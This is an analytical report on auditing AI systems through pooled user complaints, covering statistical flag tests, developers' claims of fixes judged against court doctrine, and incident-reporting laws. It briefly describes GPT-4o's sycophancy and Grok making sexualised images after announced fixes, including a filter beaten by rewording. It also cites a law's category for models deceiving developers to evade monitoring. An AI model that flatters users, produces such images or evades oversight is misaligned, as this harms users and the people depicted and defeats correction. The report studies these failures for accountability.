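A flag is based on complaints, but the auditor wants to know about harm. Dai, Gradu and colleagues connect the two through relative risk, the rate of harm in a group divided by the rate among all users. They also define a report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. If a group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the ratio for all users, and its share of reports is at least β times its share of users, then its relative risk is at least β/b.

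Suppose Spanish speakers send up to 25% more reports for each harmful answer than users in general, so b = 1.25. A flag at β = 2 would then mean that their risk is at least 1.6 times the average. If they sent twice as many reports, b would be 2, and the flag would be compatible with no extra risk. An auditor cannot determine b from the complaints alone, so they have to assume a value or investigate how people report.

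A second result gives the actual rate of harm, but it requires estimates of how often people report real and imagined failures. When failures are rare, even a tiny number of mistaken reports can make the calculated rate far too high. Suppose one in 20 people who receive a dangerous dose complains. If Spanish conversations produce at least two complaints per million and all are genuine, at least 40 Spanish conversations per million contain a dangerous dose. But if two Spanish speakers in a million complain about a correct answer, there may be no dangerous doses at all. A pharmacist could probably find out in an afternoon whether the complaints are genuine by checking a random sample against saved transcripts.

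### Vaccines and mortgages

COVID-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in young men. Doctors first suspected a problem from individual cases, and later studies of pooled reports identified the group at greatest risk. Dai, Gradu and colleagues ran their test on the VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis, in the order they arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set α at 0.1. At β = 2, the betting-style test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. It flagged males aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May, two days before 12- to 15-year-olds became eligible for a vaccine.

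The result depends partly on hindsight, because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. If they had tested 100 side effects at once, the threshold would have risen from 5.67 to 10.3. The detection date also depended partly on luck. When they shuffled the reports 100 times, the test flagged a group within the first 100 reports in only about 80 of the shuffles. Even so, a few dozen reports were enough to point to the right group in a country that was vaccinating millions of people.

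Mortgages were a harder case. An investigation of 2019 US loan data had found racial disparities in approvals that persisted after it controlled for applicants' finances. Dai, Gradu and colleagues asked whether complaints could have exposed these disparities. They formed 115 groups by race, sex and age from about 183,000 applicants at three of the largest lenders, and counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy level of debt relative to income. Nobody had collected complaints, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. In the first, refused applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain. In the second, everyone who was refused complained. In the third, refused applicants with the worst finances were the most likely to complain.

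The table gives the average number of reports before the betting-style test flagged its first group, with that group's true relative risk in brackets.

| β | Healthy finances complain most | Everyone refused complains | Worst finances complain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
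| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

In the slowest case, one of the 100 trials had not produced a flag after 40,000 reports. Dai, Gradu and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a low β and raising it later, which their method allows without collecting new reports.

When applicants with the worst finances complained most, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average, so even a flag at β = 1.8 guaranteed a relative risk of only 0.67. The groups the test flagged were still at much higher risk than average. A faster, approximate version of the test was less reliable. With the same pattern of complaints and β = 1.6, it mostly detected who complained, since the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

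### How complaints can mislead

If every group underreports at the same rate, the test only takes longer, because each group's share of the reports stays the same. Underreporting is more serious when the rate differs between groups. Suppose Spanish speakers face four times the average risk but are half as likely as users in general to report a harmful answer. Their share of the complaints would then be only twice their share of users, and a test at β = 2 could run indefinitely without flagging them. A group's not being flagged is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

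The people at greatest risk could even send the fewest complaints, since a parent with little medical knowledge may be more likely to ask a chatbot about a dose and less likely to spot a mistake. This is a strong reason to use replayed conversations as well as complaints. Automated checks also have gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

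Coordinated complaints are a danger because the test assumes that reports arrive independently. With the bet fixed at 1, eleven false complaints in a row from Spanish-speaking accounts at the start of the test would raise a flag. Someone who wanted to hide a real problem could instead submit false complaints in other languages, since three of these more than cancel one genuine complaint in Spanish. Dai and colleagues compare this risk to review bombing, in which a crowd floods a product's page with hostile ratings. An administrator could ask for transcripts and, if the developer cooperates, match them against the developer's logs. It also helps if a flag leads only to an investigation, because a false alarm then takes some of the auditor's time but does not punish the developer.

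Outside auditors may not know the size of each group either. If Spanish speakers made up 20% of users, 40% of the complaints would be only twice their share, but an auditor who believed the figure was 10% could raise a false flag. Dai, Gradu and colleagues treat the shares as known and regard estimating them as a standard problem. Even for vaccines, they had no national figures for age and sex together, so they had to multiply the separate shares. For AI, Mengesha and colleagues note that the number of people who use a particular system is rarely public, and they recommend giving no estimate when the highest plausible figure is more than 100 times the lowest. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) also calls for better data on how many people are exposed. Developers could supply much of the data required for the test by publishing the share of users in each language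 or age group, without releasing any conversations.

The test can also miss a failure that affects everyone equally, because no group then stands out. For this reason, a comparison between languages might have missed the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. But an auditor could group reports by model version instead of by type of user, much as Dai, Gradu and colleagues suggest comparing batches of a medicine. If a developer gave a new version to 10% of users first and those users sent 40% of the complaints, the test would flag the version after about 59 reports.

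Failures that make good posts get more attention on social media. Around the time of the GPT-4o update, people on Reddit described friends and relatives whose conversations with ChatGPT had led to "spiritual delusions" and severe mental health crises, some lasting weeks. OpenAI reversed the sycophantic update within days, but Dai and colleagues knew of no post from the company that explicitly addressed the delusions. They accept that the delusions were probably harder to fix. They also suspect that likes and reposts on Twitter showed how many people had noticed the sycophancy, while the Reddit threads looked like a series of individual tragedies. News-based databases have a similar bias, and Mengesha and colleagues find that they over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English.

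A formal reporting system would give a dull complaint the same weight as a funny one. Some bias would remain, because a popular post in Spanish about a wrong dose could prompt a wave of complaints in Spanish. An auditor who sees a surge should check whether the complaints describe separate conversations, and whether those conversations happened before the post.

### Sorting complaints written in ordinary language

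To apply the test, auditors need to know which complaints concern the same kind of failure, but people describe their experiences in their own words. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) explains why grouping similar reports matters more for AI than for ordinary software. A software bug report can include the steps that caused the fault and a record of the code that failed, so one report may be enough for developers to fix it. A report about an AI model has no such record, and developers need several similar ones to identify a systematic failure.

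The Deblinder tool placed similar reports close together on a map. A developer could look for recurring themes, guess at a cause, and test the guess by finding similar examples or altering one. Ten AI practitioners tried it with a model that judged whether people in photographs were wearing glasses. The model was right more than 99% of the time, but the practitioners still found consistent failures, and extra training data aimed at those failures improved it. The approach suits tasks like this one, in which users can see for themselves that the model is wrong. It is less suited to questions about medicine doses, because few parents know the correct dose of every medicine.

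Software can now do more of the sorting. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes a system that automatically groups people's accounts of AI harm on social media, so that a new problem can be noticed as soon as people post about it. Anthropic's Clio groups conversations with Claude models and uses Claude to label the groups. Because Clio draws on conversations instead of complaints, it can include people who never realised anything was wrong. However, its purpose is to show how people use the models, not to find errors.

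Automatic grouping can undermine the test if an auditor notices a cluster of complaints and then tests those same complaints. The cluster caught the auditor's attention because it was unusually large, so the 5% limit on false flags no longer holds. The auditor can instead define the group from complaints already received and count only those that arrive afterwards, or list many possible groups in advance. An auditor who tested 50 kinds of failure in each of 20 languages would have 1,000 combinations and a threshold of 9.9. For a language with 10% of users and 40% of the complaints about one kind of failure, the flag would come after about 98 complaints of that kind.

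### What was running in 2026

In June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system in mainstream use that aggregated individual reports about AI. FLARE-AI opened to the public as a demonstration on 1 July. Only a few organisations were receiving its reports at that stage, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Reports can go to the CERT Coordination Center, which handles software vulnerabilities. Its experts review each report and can warn other companies whose products may share the flaw (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*). That helps when one flaw affects many products, but it does not show how many users of a single product have met the same failure.

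Three existing channels for reporting AI problems do not seem designed to pool ordinary users' complaints about one system and look for groups that complain unusually often. California runs a portal where developers and the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*), but a wrong painkiller dose would fall far below the legal threshold for such an incident. The state must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's (statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack). New York's portal is for people who work in AI (Laguerre, 2026, *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*). *Got a rogue AI?* (Euronews, 2026) describes a hotline on which AI agents can report one another.

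The gap may matter most for models that people download and run on their own computers. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting. When a downloaded model gives a parent the wrong dose, its developer normally has no record of the conversation to search or replay, so the parent's complaint may be the only evidence of the error.

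## When the developer says the failure has been fixed

Even when complaints reveal a pattern, the developer can often reply that it has since changed the model, and a busy auditor may then close the file. Courts hear a similar argument from defendants who have stopped the conduct they were sued over, and they treat it with suspicion. Under the voluntary cessation rule, a party cannot end a case by stopping the disputed conduct unless it is clear that the conduct will not resume. This rule applies when one side chooses to end the dispute, unlike the capable-of-repetition exception, which covers disputes that end on their own.

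### The director who resigned

Hancock, a partner at Lehman Brothers, sat on the boards of three pairs of companies, one of which was Sears Roebuck and Bond Stores. The US government regarded each pair as competitors, and antitrust law barred anyone from directing two large competing companies at once. Soon after the government sued, Hancock resigned from one company in each pair and told the court he did not intend to return. The trial judge did not see "the slightest threat" of another violation and dismissed the suit.

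In *United States v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1953), U.S. Supreme Court Justice Tom Clark wrote that Hancock's resignations from the boards had not made the case moot. Hancock was "free to return to his old ways", and the public had an interest in learning whether his directorships were legal. A defendant could still have such a case dismissed by showing that there was no reasonable expectation of a repeat, but Clark called that burden "a heavy one" that a promise alone did not meet.

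The government lost anyway, because keeping a case alive is easier than winning an order against the defendant. To issue an order, a judge must find a "cognizable danger of recurrent violation", more than a mere possibility. Clark told judges to consider whether the promise was sincere, how effectively the defendant had stopped and, in some cases, the character of the past violations. He found that the trial judge had reasonable grounds for refusing an order against Hancock.

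Justice William Douglas dissented because he was more concerned with Lehman than with Hancock himself. Hancock had testified in 1940 that when Lehman raised money for a company, its "traditional practice" was to ask for a seat on the board. If that practice continued, Hancock's resignation would not stop a colleague from taking a similar seat elsewhere. An auditor could raise the same concern about a withdrawn model, since the developer may still use the training methods that produced the failure.

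### Promises that fail and one that succeeded

In 1992 environmental groups sued Laidlaw, a company whose wastewater plant in South Carolina had repeatedly discharged more mercury into a river than its permit allowed. Laidlaw later complied with most of the permit's terms, and an appeals court held that this made the case moot. The company then closed the plant. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Friends of the Earth, Inc. v. Laidlaw Environmental Services (TOC), Inc.* (2000), Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the compliance or the closure could end the case only by making it "absolutely clear" that the violations could not reasonably be expected to recur. Laidlaw said it had dismantled the plant and put it up for sale, but it still held the discharge permit. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether the closure met that standard.

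Ginsburg also explained that a risk can be too speculative to justify starting a lawsuit but serious enough to keep one going. One reason is that the courts may have spent years on the case by the time a defendant stops, and abandoning it could waste more than it saves. An auditor could sensibly do the same, declining to open an investigation over a remote risk but keeping an existing one open until the developer shows that the risk is gone.

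Nike met the burden in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Already, LLC v. Nike, Inc.* (2013). It had sued a small rival, Already, for selling shoes that it said copied its Air Force 1 design, and Already countersued to have Nike's trademark declared invalid. Nike then promised, unconditionally and irrevocably, to make no trademark claim against Already, its distributors or its customers over Already's existing designs or future "colorable imitations" of them, meaning close variants. Chief Justice John Roberts found this promise broad enough to end the case. Once Nike had shown how much the promise covered, Already, which knew its own plans, had to point to a shoe outside it. Already named none, and Roberts treated such a shoe as imaginary.

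Nike could make that promise because it decides whom it sues. No developer can promise as firmly that a language model will never repeat an error, because nobody chooses each of its answers. Clark told judges to consider a defendant's sincerity, but sincerity is weaker evidence about an AI failure than about a banker's directorships, because an honest developer's repair may still not work.

A much weaker promise failed to end the case in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, alleged that the government had put him on its No Fly List partly because of his religion, and that FBI agents had offered to help remove him if he informed on people at his mosque. The government took him off the list in 2016, while his suit was pending, and an official later declared that it would not relist him "based on the currently available information".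 Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for a unanimous Court that this promise covered only what Fikre had already done. The government might list him again if he attended a particular mosque or refused another request to inform.

A developer gives a similar assurance when it confirms that the exact prompt in a complaint now gets a safe answer. This doesn't show that the next parent who asks about a slightly different dose will also get a safe answer.

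The government also argued that Fikre had been off the list for years and had presumably mixed freely with other members of his religion. Gorsuch replied that the passage of time did not end the case, and that Fikre might have avoided such contact for fear of being listed again. A fall in complaints about a chatbot's medical answers is similarly ambiguous, because people who no longer trust those answers may have stopped asking for them.

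The government did not have to admit that it had been wrong, since Gorsuch was concerned only with what it could prove about its future conduct. Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately that he did not read the decision as requiring the government to disclose classified information. Developers similarly worry that publishing the details of a safety filter will help people get around it, but they could show the details to an auditor in confidence.

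### The plaintiff who withdrew

In all these cases, the party accused of wrongdoing had to prove that the dispute was over. In June 2026 the Supreme Court placed the same burden on a plaintiff. Lindsay Hecox, a transgender student at Boise State University, had sued over an Idaho law that barred her from women's teams, and the lower courts had blocked the state from applying it to her. The Supreme Court agreed in July 2025 to review the case. In September, Hecox told the Justices that she would stop playing any women's sport the law covered and asked them to treat her case as moot.

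Justice Brett Kavanaugh concluded that Hecox's case "is not moot" in the third footnote of his majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), which also decided her case. He wrote that Hecox, as "the party asserting mootness", bore the "formidable burden" described in *Already*. She was still enrolled at the university, and in 2022 she had declared that she intended to play club soccer for the rest of her time there. She had changed her position only after the Court took her case, and she might change it again. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two others, wrote that the case was moot.

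*An Open Letter to the Supreme Court* had argued before the ruling that the case was moot. Hecox had also tried to dismiss her suit permanently, but a trial judge struck out the dismissal because both sides had agreed to pause proceedings in the trial court. Kavanaugh's footnote does not discuss this attempt. The letter pointed out that a permanent dismissal stops a plaintiff from reviving a claim, whereas dismissing a case does not stop a defendant from resuming the disputed conduct. This distinction seems sound, and an auditor should similarly give more weight to a safeguard that binds a developer's later releases than to the developer's stated intentions.

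The footnote places the burden on whoever says the dispute is over. For an AI audit, that could include a client that has stopped using the product or a user who withdraws a complaint. If the mother who received the dangerous dose drops her complaint, the failure rate stays the same for other parents.

### Patches, rollbacks and retired models

A patch changes part of the system, such as its instructions or a filter on its answers, and leaves the rest running. It is usually the quickest repair and often the narrowest, so an auditor should ask whether it covers close variants of the original failure, just as Nike's promise not to sue covered close imitations of the shoes in dispute.

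A rollback to an earlier version can be more convincing if that version had been in use for some time without the fault, but it does not prevent a later update from reintroducing the fault. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025, for example, could not by itself stop a later round of training from rewarding flattery again.

Retiring the model is like closing Laidlaw's plant. The old model will give no more bad answers, but the developer still has the data and training methods that produced it, much as Laidlaw still had its permit. OpenAI's goblins, which became more common in GPT-5.5 despite the company's fix, are a small example.

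### Grok after the announced fixes

A more serious case began around the start of 2026, when people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and some children in photographs. According to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026), xAI described the failure as an "isolated" lapse. On 9 January, Grok began telling users of X, Musk's social network, that they needed a paid subscription to create or edit images. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that people could still create images in the separate Grok app without subscribing.

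On 14 January, X announced broader restrictions, as Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. The company said it had taken "technological measures" to stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. According to Quartz, the technology news site The Verge tried the updated system and still obtained sexualised images by slightly rewording its requests.

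Nine Reuters reporters then gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, in some cases telling it that the person was vulnerable or had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts chance could explain the difference. X and xAI did not answer questions about whether they had changed anything between the two rounds. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama produced no images when given the same or nearly the same prompts, so the failure was evidently avoidable.

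One part of the repair, X's block on Grok generating sexualised images in public posts, did seem to work. The reporters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing "the same flood" of these images, but they gave no count and their tests covered only two weeks, so this is modest evidence of a lasting fix. An auditor who checked only public posts might have closed the case while the chatbot was still producing the images in private.

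### What would show that a failure will not return

The developer should first be able to say what caused the failure. If the overdoses have more than one cause, fixing the most common one would produce a large improvement that could look like a complete repair in a short test. The developer can check its explanation by removing the supposed cause to see whether the failure stops, then restoring the cause in a test copy to see whether the failure returns. A good test result is still useful if the cause is unknown, but no one can say which later change might undo the improvement.

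The next step is to replay the original cases on both the old and new systems. Suppose the old chatbot answered the mother's question with an overdose once in every 50 attempts. An unrepaired chatbot would pass a single replay 98% of the time and 50 in a row 36% of the time. It would pass 150 in a row only about 5% of the time, so that many clean replays would be much stronger evidence of a change. If the developer has not kept the old version, the auditor cannot measure its failure rate, and so cannot tell how many replays are enough. The replays should also include reworded questions, because a small change of wording got past Grok's new restrictions.

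Even a perfect replay covers only questions like those in the complaints. To set an upper bound on the failure rate in general use, the auditor needs many fresh trials that resemble real conversations. The table applies the rule of three and also gives the number of trials needed if the auditor decides beforehand to tolerate one failure. The last column shows how many daily failures could remain on a service with 10 million conversations a day.

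| Rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 10 |

None of these results would make it "absolutely clear" that the failure could not recur. A system used this heavily cannot meet that standard, so an auditor has to name a failure rate that would be low enough.

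Releasing the fix and waiting for complaints is a poor substitute for running trials. Suppose the chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day about children's medicines, and one in 20 parents who are told a dangerous dose reports it. If someone checked all 300,000 conversations from the first 30 days and found no overdose, that would rule out a rate above one in 100,000. Receiving no complaints over the same period would rule out only a rate above one in 5,000. The chatbot could have recommended 60 overdoses that month and still have had a 5% chance of drawing no complaint.

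The evidence also goes out of date. Gorsuch called the decision in *Fikre* "provisional" because new facts might later lead to a different result, and a clean result for one model version is provisional too. A developer that releases a new version every ten weeks or so could not redo every investigation in full, but it could add the original cases and their variants to the tests that every release must pass. These tests would be the closest a developer could come to Nike's promise, since they would apply to models that do not exist yet.

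### Whether a heavy burden punishes quick repair

A developer that fixes a fault within a day may resent having to run three million trials afterwards, particularly if a competitor that denies having the same fault runs none. The requirement could also encourage companies to fix faults quietly so that no one asks for proof.

The courts reduce this problem by separating scrutiny from punishment. Hancock's resignations did not end the case against him, but they helped him avoid an order. In *Laidlaw*, the trial judge refused to issue an order because the company had come into substantial compliance, but still imposed a penalty of $405,800, a little over a third of what the company had gained by exceeding its mercury limit. An auditor can likewise keep a file open without delaying the repair or criticising the developer for making it. The developer should release a promising fix immediately,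 keep a copy of the old system, and gather proof that the fix works while users have the benefit of it.

Someone would still have to read all the false alarms from three million trials. For a harmless habit, such as mentioning goblins, a few thousand trials would be plenty. If the overdoses occur only in conversations about children's medicines, the developer could test just those conversations and might need far fewer than three million trials.

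## What incident-reporting laws do with harms too small to report singly

A developer can find a recurring error, fix it and prove that the fix works without telling a regulator, unless a reporting law covers the error. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require some AI companies to report incidents. One hypothetical case shows how much their definitions of an incident cover.

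Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and in one of every 100,000 it tells someone to take a medicine at the wrong time. It might say to take thyroid tablets with breakfast, although food makes the body absorb less of the drug. Nobody is seriously injured, but each person feels unwell for two days. The chatbot makes 100 of these mistakes a day, or 36,500 a year, and together its users spend 73,000 days a year feeling unwell.

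### The three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The statute, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
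3. loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

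The medication errors fall outside all four categories, and would even if they were much more harmful. If one error in 500 put someone in hospital, the chatbot would seriously injure 73 people a year, each in a separate conversation. Treating the release of the faulty model as a single incident would not be enough to make the errors reportable, because bad advice about tablets is not help with a weapon, an unsupervised crime or an escape from control. The third category, loss of control, has no minimum number of victims, and the act does not define the term, but applying it to an ordinary mistake would be a strained reading.

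The fourth category requires no injury. California therefore already treats some behaviour as worth reporting because of what it might lead to, but only if that could be a catastrophe.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same four categories and the same "single incident" wording. New York repealed the first version of its law and replaced it with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which is close to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the core requirements in all three states as substantially the same. The medication errors would almost certainly fall outside New York's law too.

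All three states plan annual reports with anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These totals will include only incidents that each met the reporting threshold, so they cannot reveal a pattern among smaller harms. California and Illinois also require developers releasing a new frontier model to publish a way for people to contact them, but neither state requires them to count the complaints they receive.

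From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must check whether the developer has followed the act's rules on transparency reports and on its "frontier AI framework", a published account of how it manages catastrophic risks. The audit does not cover the rules on reporting incidents, which are in a separate section. The auditor will still see part of how the developer handles critical safety incidents, because the framework must describe how it identifies and responds to them. But nothing in the act would lead the auditor to check how often a chatbot tells users the wrong time to take a pill.

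### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act has a much lower threshold. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Serious harm to one person's health is enough, so if Article 73 covered the chatbot, its provider would have to report each of the 73 hospital cases but none of the mild ones.

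The category for fundamental rights could sometimes cover small harms that add up. If a recruitment system rejects women slightly more often than equally qualified men, no single rejection proves bias, but the pattern may show unlawful discrimination. The medication errors cannot be reported this way, because an accidental mistake about a tablet does not normally breach anyone's fundamental rights.

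Article 73 gives providers two days to report a "widespread infringement", which the act defines as a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. This is the article's clearest reference to scale, but it seems only to shorten the deadline, because the basic duty to report covers only serious incidents.

The duty also applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or law enforcement, and a general chatbot is not normally one of them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the article's start date. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments do not postpone Article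 73 by name, but it seems unlikely to bind anyone before the first of those dates.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on how the AI Act's incident-reporting article should work. The final guidance had not appeared by the following summer, when the Future of Privacy Forum published *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

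A separate article already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. This duty is more relevant to a popular chatbot, but the act has only one definition of a serious incident, so 36,500 mild errors would still not qualify. Even conspicuous failures may fall outside the act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable, but that future ones may not be.

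| Law | Reporting duty starts | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | 15 days after discovery |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably the start of 2027 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | 72 hours after they have good reason to believe that an incident occurred |
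| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Formally August 2026; in practice probably December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |

The three states also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) sets out New York's deadlines. The Illinois start date is less certain because Davis Wright Tremaine appears to say the reporting duty starts in 2028, along with the framework duty, but the statute's reporting section has no start date of its own.

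One recent EU rule depends partly on what a system does repeatedly. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers a system not intended for this purpose if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Reuters reporters kept obtaining sexualised images from Grok after the announced fixes, so those images were certainly reproducible, although the ban covers only some images of that kind. An error that occurs once in 100,000 conversations might not count as reproducible, and the ban does not cover medical advice in any case.

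### Medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sets the same deadlines for reporting serious incidents as Article 73 of the AI Act: 15, ten and two days. Unlike the AI Act, it also requires manufacturers, under Article 88, to report statistically significant increases in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. This duty applies only if the increase could significantly affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks and has led, or may lead, to unacceptable risks to health or safety.

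The manufacturer measures the increase against the expected rate it gave in the device's technical documentation. It also chooses the statistical method and the observation period, and must record both in its monitoring plan.

Suppose a company sells a medication-timing chatbot as a medical device. The chatbot has a million conversations a month, and the company has declared an expected error rate of one in 500,000, or two errors a month. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the chatbot will make about ten errors a month. At the declared rate, ten or more would occur in only about one month in 20,000, so the company would soon have a trend to report if it checked every conversation and judged the extra risk unacceptable.

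A company that relied on complaints would take much longer. If one user in 20 complained, it would receive about six complaints in a year, compared with an expected one or so. That difference is also unlikely to be due to chance, but a developer that updated its model every ten weeks would have changed it five times by then.

The company could also have declared an error rate of one in 100,000 from the start. Ten errors a month would then be what it expected, and Article 88 would not apply however long they continued. A reviewer might object to such a high figure, but a duty to report increases can still miss a fault that was present from the first day.

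There is little public evidence of how well Article 88 works. Authorities do not routinely publish trend reports, and the module of the EU's device database that should receive them was not among those that became compulsory in May 2026. The regulation applies only to products that their makers intend for a medical purpose, so a general chatbot could give the same wrong answer to far more people without its developer having to count the errors.

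### Vehicle defects

US vehicle law avoids the problem of choosing a baseline by requiring manufacturers to report the counts themselves. Congress created this early-warning system in the TREAD Act of 2000 to give the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) better data, after the agency had failed to act on a pattern of tyre failures. In July 1998 Sam Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm, told NHTSA about 21 cases of tread separation on Firestone tyres. The agency did not open an investigation until May 2000, and it eventually linked the tyres to about 270 deaths.

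Since 2003, larger car makers have had to report every quarter how many consumer complaints, warranty claims, property-damage claims and field reports they received. They must break these figures down by model, model year and type of component, and say how many vehicles they produced. They must list claims involving death or injury individually. These reports are due whether or not anyone has identified a trend.

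Under a similar duty, the developer of the general chatbot would report roughly 450 complaints about medication times each quarter, alongside some 900 million conversations, if one affected user in 20 complained. A regulator could compare that rate with the previous quarter's or a competitor's. But if the form had only a broad category for "health", those 450 complaints could easily go unnoticed among thousands of others.

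The reports would also be slow. Car makers have 60 days after the end of each quarter to file, so a fault that began on the first day of a quarter could take five months to appear in the figures.

NHTSA has used the reports in investigations of car defects, but it has also missed serious defects despite having relevant data. In 2007 the head of one of its screening teams proposed investigating airbags that had failed to open in Chevrolet Cobalts and Saturn Ions, citing 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 field reports. An agency panel saw no clear trend and declined. General Motors began recalling the cars in 2014 because a faulty ignition switch could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

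In 2015 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that NHTSA neither verified that manufacturers' early-warning data were complete nor followed standard statistical practices when analysing them. That year Honda agreed to pay $70 million in penalties for reporting failures, including leaving out 1,729 claims of death or injury over 11 years. A duty to report trends in AI failures would need similar penalties and a regulator with enough statisticians to analyse the reports.

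### Should AI law include a trend duty?

The main argument for a new requirement is that enforcing the present laws more strictly would not help. A developer could obey all four and never report the medication errors, even if there were ten times as many. People outside the company would have to rely on voluntary reporting systems, which rarely have figures for total use.

Large developers can already produce much of the necessary information. OpenAI voluntarily published figures showing that hateful content in ChatGPT's answers more than doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, an increase probably too large to be chance. None of the four laws would have required OpenAI to report the increase.

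However, a duty to report trends could discourage developers from looking for problems, because a company that never measures its failure rate has no increase to report. The law would also have to require measurement. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and the European Union's amendments require the Commission to issue guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. The template could include a method for detecting trends, but it is voluntary, according to the preamble, and could not create a new duty to report.

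False alarms are another serious problem. A developer that tested 1,000 kinds of failure in 20 languages every month, at the usual 5% significance level, would get about 1,000 false alarms a month. Stricter thresholds would remove most of them but would delay the detection of real failures. State officials who receive reports about possible catastrophes should not have to search for those reports among hundreds of false alarms.

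An increase in reported errors may also reflect a change in how people use the system. If twice as many users ask about medicines, the number of errors will probably double even if the chatbot is no less accurate. A more visible complaint button would also raise the number of complaints. Developers would need to report errors as a share of relevant conversations, and they could count those conversations only by scanning people's questions about their health. It is also easier to set a stable baseline for medical devices because they usually change less often than chatbots.

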